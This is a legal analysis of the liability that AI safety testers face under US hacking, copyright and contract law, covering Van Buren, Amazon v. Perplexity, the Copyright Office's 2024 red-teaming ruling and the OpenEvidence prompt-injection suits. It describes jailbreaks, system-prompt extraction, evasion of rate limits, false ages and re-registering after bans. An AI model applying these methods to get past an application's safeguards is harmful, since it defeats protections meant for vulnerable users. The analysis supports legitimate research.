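In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the analytics company hiQ was using bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The court concluded in 2019 that the CFAA probably doesn't cover pages anyone can view without a password, even after such a letter, and it reached the same conclusion in 2022, after *Van Buren*. Both rulings were preliminary, and LinkedIn later won on a contract claim. The rulings would help a tester whose target is a chat box on an open web page, but most companion apps require an account, so *hiQ* is of little use in the example study.

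*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is more relevant. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it also had promotional messages sent to their friends on Facebook. Facebook sent a letter demanding that Power stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms "without more" doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that Power violated it by continuing after the letter. The users' consent was no defense, because Facebook could withdraw permission to use its own computers.

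Goldman finds it bizarre that a letter, which isn't even a contract, could have more legal force than a contract. The difference is arguably justified, since a letter addressed to one person gives much better warning than terms that few people read. But better warning doesn't address Bates' other worry, because a company that dislikes a tester's findings can still send a letter at any time without giving a good reason.

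### AI agents that use people's accounts

A more recent case raises the question of who is using the website when software does the clicking. The AI company Perplexity sells a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity more than once that it had no permission to do this, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had previously applied *Power Ventures* to AI agents.

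The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but never communicated with Amazon's servers. So the user accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

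The decision protects the companies that make testing tools more than it protects the testers. If a researcher has an AI agent hold the 500 conversations, the researcher is the user and therefore the one accessing the app. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes in its headline that the user might violate hacking law even though the agent can't.

Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose ordinary Comet users to criminal charges. But those users had valid Amazon accounts, and Amazon had sent its warnings to Perplexity. A researcher who has personally received a demand to stop is in a weaker position. Smith also limited the ruling to the facts in the record and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

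### What prosecutors have promised

The Justice Department rewrote its CFAA charging policy in May 2022, a year after *Van Buren*. Under the new policy, breaking a website's terms is not enough to justify federal charges. The department's examples of such violations included creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, almost exactly what Wilson and Mislove had planned. The policy makes a narrow exception for contracts that bar someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances. It also treats permission as withdrawn once a person receives and understands a clear written demand to stop, as in *Power Ventures*.

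A separate part of the policy directs prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, which means testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs, argued in October 2025 that the policy does not cover AI testing for harms unrelated to security.

The wording supports HackerOne. A companion app that describes a method of self-harm to a teenager who asked for one has failed badly, but nobody has broken into anything. A tester who used a jailbreak to get that answer could claim to have found a vulnerability. That claim would be harder to make if an ordinary message produced the answer, though this may be the more worrying result because real teenagers send ordinary messages.

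All of this is guidance for federal prosecutors, and a later Attorney General could withdraw it. It doesn't stop a company from suing under the CFAA.

### Three versions of the example study

Suppose the researcher opens one account with their real name and age on an app that accepts anyone with an email address, then runs the self-harm conversations through a script. They have broken the rule against automation and perhaps the rules on content, but the app lets them in, and under *Van Buren* their purpose is irrelevant. Even under Bates' stricter 2018 reading, using a bot was not a crime if its operator was allowed to use the site. A federal prosecution would be very unlikely to succeed, and under the 2022 policy, prosecutors should not bring one.

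The researcher does have to stay within their own account. If they read another user's chats, they would be entering a part of the system that is closed to them, and good intentions would be no defense under *Van Buren*.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify, and none of these rulings deals with them. A company might argue that its hidden system prompt is like Folder X, and that tricking the model into repeating it is like breaking into the folder. The researcher could answer that a filter or a refusal isn't an authentication gate, because it is meant to block the same answers for everyone and doesn't check who is asking. The researcher's argument seems stronger under *Sandvig v. Barr*. It's less certain under *Van Buren*, because Barrett asked whether a person can enter an area and did not require the barrier to check identity. Getting around a safeguard may also raise a copyright question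 under Section 1201, which forbids circumventing certain technical controls.

Suppose the researcher gives some of the accounts a teenager's age. This is a false statement to get an account, as in the Drew case. Bates would have considered it a violation in 2018, but under his 2020 ruling it isn't one. A box that accepts any date of birth doesn't authenticate anybody, and the researcher logs in with passwords the app issued. The researcher may also get less access than an honest adult would, if the app puts teenagers in a restricted mode. The 2022 policy supports the same conclusion, since a fictional teenager on a companion app is much like a fictional applicant on a job site.

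The answer could change if the app checks identity documents and the researcher submits someone else's. That resembles using borrowed business details, which Bates declined to rule on. An ID check also looks much more like an authentication gate than a date-of-birth box does. Using another person's documents could break other laws as well.

In the third version, the company notices the 20 accounts, bans them, and sends the researcher a letter withdrawing permission to use the app. The researcher opens new accounts under other names to finish the study. This could well be a crime. *Power Ventures* points to liability, *hiQ* doesn't help the researcher because the app requires a login, and *Sandvig v. Barr* leaves the question open. The Justice Department would regard the researcher's access as unauthorized from the day the researcher read the letter.

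The gap HackerOne identified matters most here. Before the letter, the policy's rule on terms of service protects testers whatever they are testing for. After it, they need the exception for security research, which may not cover a study of how an app answers distressed teenagers. A tester checking whether chat logs can be stolen could therefore have a better claim to leniency than one checking whether the app encourages self-harm.

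The legal effect of a ban is less clear when the company sends no letter. If the company closes an account automatically and gives no reason, the researcher could argue that it closed only that account and did not bar them personally. That argument is weaker if the closure notice forbids them to open another account. A cautious researcher would stop testing once banned and ask the company in writing whether they may continue, though returning after a refusal would be legally riskier.

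The company could also sue under the CFAA, and the $5,000 threshold might not protect the researcher. The district judge in the Amazon case counted toward the threshold the hours that employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of an engineer's time would be enough. The researcher could reply that Barrett described "loss" in terms of harm to data and systems, which 500 ordinary conversations wouldn't cause. Smith didn't decide the question in *Perplexity*.

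### State and foreign laws

State computer crime laws don't always match the CFAA. California's applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. Amazon argued in the Perplexity case that California's law defines access more broadly than the CFAA and doesn't require that the person obtained any information. Smith thought Amazon might be right about the definition but rejected the state claim because the user was still the one accessing Amazon. That left open whether breaking a website's terms could by itself count as acting without permission in California.

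Other countries' courts don't have to follow *Van Buren* either. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". A prosecutor could argue that consent to chat with a companion app by hand doesn't cover questioning it with a script. The knowledge requirement would protect many ordinary users, who never read the terms, but probably not a researcher who studied them before starting. The Act contained no defense for good-faith research when Parliament passed it, so a researcher in London who tests an American app shouldn't rely on the US rulings.

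## Does getting past an application's safeguards break copyright law?

A tester who gets past an application's safeguards by writing messages to it probably doesn't break copyright law. The doubt comes from Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It forbids breaking the digital locks on films, music, software and other copyrighted works. Breaking the lock is generally a violation in itself, even if the person then uses the work lawfully.

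An AI application contains software, which copyright usually protects. If the safeguards that block some requests count as locks, a jailbreak could violate Section 1201 as well as the terms of service. In 2023 researchers asked for an exemption. An official denied the request but concluded that the researchers probably didn't need an exemption.

### What counts as breaking a lock

Section 1201 applies when someone circumvents a technological measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The statute defines both parts of this test:

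- To circumvent a measure is to descramble or decrypt a work, or to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.
- A measure effectively controls access if it ordinarily makes people apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, before they can reach the work.

Under these definitions, the encryption on a DVD controls access to the film because an approved player applies a key that the film's owner has authorized. A program that decrypts the disc without permission circumvents the encryption.

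A copyright owner who sues can ask for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If a court counted each of the example study's 500 conversations as one act, the researcher would owe between $100,000 and $1.25 million. Circumvention is a crime only if the person does it willfully and for financial gain, so most academic testing is not a crime.

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, including one for security testing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. People who want an exemption have to show that their planned use is lawful and that the ban on circumvention is what hinders it. The Librarian can't release anyone from a contract.

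### The case for an exemption, and the case against

Jonathan Weiss made the first request, asking that researchers be free to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for legal protection of good-faith hacking, made a broader request to cover all "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful output. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but they feared that it didn't extend to harms unrelated to security. The example study may fall into this gap, and into a similar one in the Justice Department's charging policy.

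The Council said researchers have to get around account requirements, rate limits and guardrails, and argued that possible liability under Section 1201 discouraged them from doing so. A group of academics led by Kevin Klyman added that the risk of losing an account could deter researchers by itself, and that the legal risk made this worse. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of the research.

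Most opponents came from the software and entertainment industries. ACT, a trade association for app developers, said that the exemption had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets". The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it. Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, thought it was too early to make rules for AI this way.

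The opponents' most damaging objection was that nobody had identified a digital lock. They said researchers were running into terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power over. This argument later helped researchers, because it implies that jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't violate Section 1201.

### Logins and rate limits

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, recommended against the exemption. The final rule followed her advice, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

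She limited her analysis to generative AI offered as an online service, because all the researchers' examples were of that kind. She did not object to the research itself. If anyone had a valid infringement claim against it, she thought all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. But she doubted that they were bypassing any digital locks.

A login is the clearest example of an access control, since it requires a password or a key. Perlmutter warned that breaking into a login system, for instance through a backdoor, could violate Section 1201 and other laws. The researchers, however, had described opening a new account after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts that have considered the matter hold that using a valid password without permission isn't circumvention. In a 2004 case in New York, a company had entered another firm's system with a password that firm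 had generated. The court held that the company hadn't bypassed the login, because it had entered the password the login required.

Perlmutter added that she wasn't endorsing such conduct. Returning after a ban can still be a crime under the CFAA if the company has told the researcher to stay away.

Rate limits fit the definition less well than logins, because they require the user to stop supplying information for a while rather than to supply it. One of the researchers' methods was to make a script wait longer after each error message, a technique OpenAI's own documentation explains. Perlmutter regarded this as closer to obeying the limit than to evading it. For the other method, switching between internet addresses, she relied on a 2016 ruling that a block on certain internet providers didn't effectively control access, because people could still reach the website through other providers.

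### Filters, system prompts and alignment training

Perlmutter sorted guardrails into three kinds: filters, system prompts and alignment training, which changes the model itself to make it less likely to write harmful text.

She gave two reasons why getting past guardrails with a cleverly worded prompt isn't circumvention. The first is that guardrails don't require anything like a key, since a nearly infinite variety of messages will get through. The second is that the line between allowed and forbidden messages is blurry. In one test of 200 requests, a set of filters blocked up to 99% of the harmful ones but also 2% to 5% of the helpful ones.

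Her second reason is that the system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other message. The prompt defeats the purpose of the guardrail but doesn't switch it off or go around it. If the company then punishes the researcher, it is acting on its own interpretation of its terms of service.

The second reason is more convincing than the first. A filter that stops nearly every harmful request still restricts what people can get, even if many different prompts can get past it. But when a jailbreak works, the filter has checked the message and let it through, much as the login in the New York case accepted a working password.

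The DVD and Blu-ray licensors also argued that getting past a safety guardrail gives the user no more access to the underlying copyrighted work. A researcher who persuades a companion app to describe a method of self-harm gets a new answer but not the app's code. Perlmutter agreed that the evidence about which works researchers access was "thin", but she didn't need to settle the point.

The academics also mentioned fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, which can weaken its safety training. Perlmutter doubted that this was circumvention either, partly because harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect by accident.

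### The dispute over hidden instructions

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency the Register must consult, supported the exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter that new accounts and rate limits fall outside Section 1201. But it thought that a researcher does circumvent a technological measure by using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt the model was trained not to reveal.

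Perlmutter replied only that jailbreaking, as the researchers had described it, was unlikely to qualify. NTIA's example deserved a fuller answer. A system prompt is text that somebody wrote, and Claude's leaked prompts are long enough for copyright to be plausible. The fact that countless messages reach the model doesn't show that the prompt is unprotected if almost none of them reveal it. A better reply may be that the statute describes a measure that gives access to people who have the owner's authority, whereas a model trained never to reveal its instructions provides no authorized way to access them.

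Like the ban on reverse engineering, this question mainly affects testers who want to explain an app's failures, not those who only count them.

NTIA also asked Perlmutter to read the existing security exemption broadly, so that a biased or discriminatory answer could count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined. Nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. It also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and people who test an online service against its owner's wishes have neither.

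### Why an exemption wouldn't have been enough

Even if guardrails counted as access controls, the researchers had to show that Section 1201 was hindering their work. Perlmutter found that the obstacle was the companies' control over their closed online services. A company can suspend accounts, change the model or withhold information about it, regardless of what copyright law allows.

In one study, repeated jailbreak attempts on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, led to account suspensions, but the team did not say that fear of Section 1201 of U.S. copyright law stopped it from continuing. It reported no trouble testing four other chatbots. Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly banned a researcher who was studying whether it copied protected images. He opened new accounts and finished the project, and nothing shows that the company threatened him with Section 1201.

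NTIA gave more weight to researchers' general statements that the law deterred them, and pointed out that breaching a contract may have less serious consequences than violating Section 1201. Deterrence is hard to document because studies that never start leave little evidence. Perlmutter accepted that researchers didn't need to produce a threatening letter, but she wanted at least one concrete example of research that someone had dropped because of Section 1201, and she got none.

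The denial helped researchers in one respect, because a university lawyer worried about a jailbreaking study can now cite a detailed official opinion that the law probably doesn't apply. An exemption would have lasted three years and come with conditions. Perlmutter also worried that granting one might imply that all research outside its terms was illegal.

But the terms of service remained in force, and the companies could still ban testers. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might act. She also said she would have "significant reservations" about authorizing circumvention on other people's servers, partly because running AI models costs their owners money. So better evidence might not be enough to win an exemption.

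### How much weight would a court give this?

A judge might find Perlmutter's reasoning persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it, because courts interpret the statute for themselves. She mostly concluded only that the conduct was "unlikely" to fall under Section 1201 on the evidence she had, and the district court rulings she cited don't bind other judges.

Companies are still trying to use Section 1201 against people who collect data from their websites. Google sued SerpApi, which copies its search results. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile, according to Techdirt. Reddit has brought a similar suit against SerpApi, Perplexity and others. These cases concern scraping, so they matter more to testers who use scripts than to those who write jailbreaks by hand.

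### Which of an app's safeguards does the reasoning cover?

Perlmutter's examples were mainly the AI companies' own services, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. HackerOne raised the case of wrapper products, where a model's owner may welcome researchers while the company that deploys the model doesn't. HackerOne supplied no evidence, and Perlmutter mentioned the matter only in a footnote. Her reasoning about prompts should still apply to a wrapper product, since it depends on how a guardrail works, not who built it. The table applies that reasoning to a companion app and similar products.

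| Safeguard | What the tester does | Is it circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, system prompt, alignment training | Words a message so that the app gives a forbidden answer | Unlikely, according to Perlmutter |
| Secrecy of the system prompt | Gets the app to repeat its instructions | Unlikely, according to Perlmutter; yes, according to NTIA |
| Message limit | Slows the script down | Unlikely, according to Perlmutter |
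| Login | Opens another account with a valid password | Unlikely, according to Perlmutter |
| Login | Breaks into the system without valid credentials | Possibly, according to Perlmutter |
| Date-of-birth box | Enters a false date | She didn't discuss it; probably not |
| Identity check | Alters the app's traffic to skip the check | She didn't discuss it; quite possibly |
| Encrypted software in a toy or phone | Decrypts it to read the code | Outside her analysis; quite possibly |

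Rulings about passwords suggest that giving a false age isn't circumvention. One court wrote that "using deception to gain access" to copyrighted material isn't the kind of circumvention Congress had in mind. A researcher who claims to be 15 deceives the app but leaves the age check working. Altering the app's traffic so that the check never runs is much closer to bypassing a lock.

Testers can talk to a toy such as the Kumma bear without bypassing any access control, but they might have to decrypt its software to read it. The security research exemption can cover this if the tester bought the toy and is looking for security flaws, but it may not cover research into why the bear talks to children about knives.

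### The 2027 rulemaking

The next round of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On October 28, 2026, the Copyright Office announced that it intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will get a full review. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office plans to renew the security research exemption unchanged. In the same notice, the Office confirmed that academics who qualify for the data-mining exemptions may break digital locks to compile training data for AI models, but this does not help people who test applications.

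The U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Gayed describes six, none of which concerns AI research: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair, and two on video games. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) names only the repair class. Neither source identifies the other four, so it is unclear whether any of them covers AI research.

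If one of the classes covers AI research, its supporters have to file their first comments and evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. To answer Perlmutter's objections, supporters would need an example of a study abandoned because of Section 1201, or of a test that requires breaking a digital lock. If none of the classes does, it's too late to add one, because the deadline for petitions was August 24. On the usual schedule, a new exemption could then take effect in 2030 at the earliest.

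## Can a company sue a tester?

A company can sue a tester for breaking its terms of service, and in the example study it could easily show that the researcher broke them. It would have more trouble showing that the breach cost it anything. If it won, it would probably get a court order against further testing and a small sum of money, unless the test itself had caused a serious loss.

As of 2025, no AI model maker had sued to enforce its terms through damages or an injunction (a court order to stop), according to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). The best evidence therefore comes from lawsuits over scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, and from one medical AI company's lawsuits against its rivals.

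### What the company has to prove

In California, where many AI companies are based, a company suing for breach of contract has to prove that a contract existed, that the company kept its side, that the user broke the contract, and that the breach harmed the company. Other states have similar rules, though some award a token sum, such as $1, for a breach that did no harm.

A contract requires agreement. Courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but the Ninth Circuit doesn't enforce terms that are only linked somewhere on the site. Many sign-up pages instead put a notice near the button saying that using the service means accepting the terms. Whether the notice binds the user depends largely on how visible it is. Henderson and Lemley consider these requirements minimal. A companion app with a sign-up form can easily meet them, and a researcher who opens several accounts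 accepts the terms each time.

Damages are supposed to give the company what it would have had if the user had kept the promise. The company can recover losses that follow directly from the breach, but it can recover less direct losses, such as a canceled deal, only if the user knew or should have known about that risk when they accepted the terms.

A company's terms may also set a fixed charge for each breach, but courts won't enforce the charge if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. An injunction might matter more than the money to a university researcher, because it would end the study.

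### X Corp. sues its critics

The lawsuit most similar to one against a safety tester is the one Twitter's owner, X Corp., filed in July 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that reports on hate speech and misinformation. CCDH had opened a Twitter account in 2019. In February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter and reinstated many banned users, CCDH published a report estimating that ten of the reinstated accounts would bring the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. CCDH had collected the accounts' posts with a scraping tool, which Twitter's terms prohibited.

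The company, by then renamed X Corp., sued CCDH for breach of contract. It said CCDH's publications had led advertisers to pause their spending, costing it "at least tens of millions of dollars". It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH had published something false.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. His *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) rejected the contract claim because of the damages X sought. Breyer held that CCDH could not have foreseen in 2019 that Musk would buy Twitter and change its policies, or that a report on those changes would drive away advertisers. He also held that the First Amendment bars a company from using a contract claim to collect for harm to its reputation without meeting the stricter requirements of defamation law. X conceded that it would not have suffered any of the damages it claimed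 if CCDH had scraped the posts but published nothing.

X asked to amend its complaint to include the staff time it had spent responding to the scraping, possibly more than a hundred hours. Breyer refused. CCDH had used Twitter's search function to collect 9,615 public posts from ten users, and he found it implausible that this had required such a response.

### Losses from the test and losses from the report

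Breyer drew on earlier cases about undercover investigations. In one, television reporters used false résumés to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion, where they secretly filmed how it handled food. The appeals court refused to let Food Lion recover the sales it lost because of the broadcast, and the chain received only $2 in damages.

Planned Parenthood did better against activists who had infiltrated its conferences and clinics and secretly filmed its staff. The Ninth Circuit let it recover losses from the infiltration and the cost of better security, because it would probably have spent that money even if nobody had published the videos.

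The Planned Parenthood ruling is a problem for testers who use false identities. If a researcher gets past an age check by claiming to be 15, the company might demand the cost of investigating the accounts and strengthening the check. The researcher could reply that the check was already weak and the company would have needed to fix it anyway. But the First Amendment argument that protected CCDH wouldn't defeat the claim, because these costs don't depend on publication.

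The rule about foreseeable losses would also protect the researcher less than it protected CCDH. CCDH joined Twitter years before the events in its report, but the researcher signs up to measure how the app handles self-harm and can foresee that a bad result will lead customers to leave. The First Amendment is therefore the better defense against claims for losses caused by the published paper.

The law professor Eric Goldman likes the outcome of the X case more than its reasoning. In *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, he suggests that Breyer confused whether a breach caused harm with how to calculate the damages. Goldman thinks the ruling may be a "one-off" and doubts that another judge would reach the same conclusion on different facts.

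X appealed, arguing that Breyer had turned a "garden-variety" contract case into one about free speech, as MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reported. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and the Knight Institute's page on *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the decision as pending. The judges appeared skeptical of X, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

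### Does it matter whether the tester has an account?

A company has a much stronger case against someone who has accepted its terms, as LinkedIn's contract claim against the analytics company hiQ shows. In November 2022, Judge Edward Chen ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by having contractors open fake accounts. He left for trial the question of whether LinkedIn had given up its right to complain about the scraping by tolerating it for years. The case never reached trial because in December 2022 hiQ, which had largely stopped operating, agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. The parties negotiated the sum, so it is weak evidence of what a court would have awarded.

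In January 2024 Chen rejected a similar claim by Meta that Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram. As Henderson and Lemley explain, Bright Data could collect public posts without logging in or having an account that was subject to those terms. Meta dropped the case the following month. Like the CFAA rulings in *hiQ*, this ruling is of little use to a tester who has to sign up first.

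Facebook obstructed New York University's Ad Observatory without suing. The project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them and how advertisers had targeted them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its research tools. It said the extension collected data without permission, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook never had to prove in court that the researchers had broken a contract or caused damage.

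### Why many AI terms may be hard to enforce

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that many AI terms would fail in court. They focus mainly on terms that restrict how people use a model or the text it produces, such as OpenAI's ban on using outputs to train competing models.

Copyright generally protects only what a human created. A model's output and its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) probably don't qualify. A company that can't sue for copyright infringement may sue for breach of contract instead. But contract law is state law, and federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. On this argument, a company can't use its terms of service to control text that Congress left free to copy.

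Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agreed to it, and many courts follow that decision. In 2022, the Second Circuit took the opposite approach and held that copyright law preempted a contract claim by Genius, a lyrics site that had sued Google for copying its transcriptions of lyrics it didn't own.

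In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, went further in X's case against Bright Data. He reasoned that X's terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, would create a "private copyright system" that conflicted with the one Congress enacted. X didn't own its users' posts. Alsup's *Order Dismissing Complaint* also noted that X was selling its own tools for extracting the same data. The law firm Skadden (2024) warned that the decision could have significant implications for companies that rely on terms of use to prevent scraping.

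Under this reasoning, bans on competing products are the easiest to challenge. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive, because they concern conduct more than copying and often serve the public. They also think AI companies might choose not to sue, because many of them train their models on scraped websites and a ruling that strengthened terms of service could be used against them.

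### Terms that control access to a service

Most of the researcher's actions in the example study concern the use of someone else's service and have little to do with copying. They include giving a false age, opening 20 accounts and running a script. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can generally decide who may use its service, but add that this doesn't entitle it to impose any condition it likes. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also enforce its terms by deleting accounts, while one that has released its weights for download can't take them back.

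Preemption would therefore help the researcher most in defending the publication of transcripts, which involves copying text that the company probably doesn't own. It would help much less in defending the false ages. Whether it would help against a ban on scripts depends on the company's objection. A claim that the researcher copied the companion's replies would resemble the one X lost, but a claim about the load on the company's servers would have little to do with copyright.

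Companies can also sue over server load without relying on a contract. The claim is called trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property. In California, the company has to show injury to the property itself. The state's supreme court set that rule in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), after a former employee's mass emails had distracted Intel's staff without harming its computers. In November 2024, Judge Alsup let X pursue an amended trespass claim because X now alleged that scraping had caused server failures and slowed the site for users. A test of five hundred conversations shouldn't cause failures or slowdowns in a working app.

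### Can the model provider sue?

The provider of the underlying model is in a weaker position than the wrapper developer, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If the companion app runs on Claude and its users never accepted Anthropic's policy, Anthropic probably has no contract with the researcher to enforce. That could change if users also accept Anthropic's policy when they sign up for the app.

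The provider might instead accuse the researcher of inducing the developer to break its contract with the provider. In California, the provider would have to prove that the researcher knew about that contract and intended to cause a breach, and that a breach followed and caused damage. A researcher who has read the provider's terms may well know that the developer must stop its users from jailbreaking the model, but can know this without intending to make the developer break its promise.

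X made a similar claim against CCDH, which had allegedly used another organization's login to get Twitter data from Brandwatch, an analytics company. Breyer rejected that claim too. According to Goldman, X hadn't adequately alleged that CCDH induced Brandwatch to break its contract, and any breach by Brandwatch hadn't caused the advertisers to leave.

### OpenEvidence sues its rivals

OpenEvidence runs an AI application that answers medical questions for doctors. In February 2025, it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts. In its complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) accused them of "dozens" of prompt injection attacks meant to make its AI reveal proprietary information, reportedly including its system prompt, so they could build a copycat product.

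The main claim was theft of trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reported that Pathway had allegedly posed as a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around a restriction on who could use the application. Another claim relied on Section 1201, according to *AI trade secret case*, on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* says Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the case in June 2025, calling it an attempt, based on speculation, to thwart competition.

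The case ended without a ruling on any of this. Doximity, a medical technology company that OpenEvidence was also suing, announced in August that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October but kept the right to sue again. It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

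OpenEvidence had sued a third competitor, Veracity Health, for violating its terms of service to get information from the product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported a settlement in November 2025, but the settlement terms were not available. In the remaining case, against Doximity, two rivals told the judge later that month that OpenEvidence was using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

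These lawsuits don't show that an AI company would sue a safety researcher. A rival that obtains a system prompt can use it to build a competing product, so the company has a reason to sue to protect its market share and can claim lost profits. A researcher who publishes a failure rate isn't selling anything. Suing that researcher would also draw attention to the failures, and the researcher could raise free speech defenses that would do little for a company accused of secretly copying a product.

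However, a researcher might use the same methods, a false identity and prompt injection, to find out why an app fails. If a court decided that extracting a system prompt this way was theft of a trade secret, its reasoning could also apply to researchers, especially those who published the prompt. They would have a reasonable defense, since trade secret law permits reverse engineering, but courts disagree on whether a contract can take that permission away.

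Companies can also pressure researchers without suing. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking the terms by distilling the companies' models.

### Which defenses protect the testing itself?

A court can refuse to enforce a contract term when the public interest against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. This defense could protect the testing as well as the publication, because the court would be refusing to enforce the clause that forbids the test. In the CCDH case, the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have argued that X shouldn't be able to use its terms to shut down research in the public interest. They call automated collection of public data one of the most important tools for studying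 social media independently. Breyer didn't reach this argument, because he had already rejected the claim over damages. The Ninth Circuit could avoid it in the same way.

The argument is harder to make for a companion app, whose conversations aren't public data. It also works better against some clauses than others. A judge might well agree that a company shouldn't be able to forbid people to check whether its product encourages self-harm. But a ban on asking for methods of self-harm serves a good purpose, and Henderson and Lemley would sometimes like courts to enforce rules of that kind. The researcher would have to argue that the ban is sensible in general but shouldn't apply to someone testing the app's safeguards.

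#### Laws against suits that punish speech

California and most other states have laws against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. Under California's law, a tester who is sued can ask the court to strike a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The company then has to show that it will probably win. If it can't, the court strikes the claim and the company pays the tester's legal fees. This helps testers who might otherwise run out of money before winning.

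Breyer treated CCDH's data collection as newsgathering, so California's anti-SLAPP law covered the scraping as well as the reports. The researcher in the example study has a good argument for the same treatment, since they are gathering evidence for a paper on a public issue. But an anti-SLAPP law mainly gets rid of weak claims early, so a company that can prove a breach and a real loss from the test can still win. California's law also doesn't apply to federal claims, such as one under the CFAA, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether such state laws apply in federal court.

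#### Bans on publishing reviews and benchmarks

Software companies banned the publication of benchmarks long before they sold AI. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then changed its license to prohibit users from publishing benchmarks. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which are still called DeWitt clauses.

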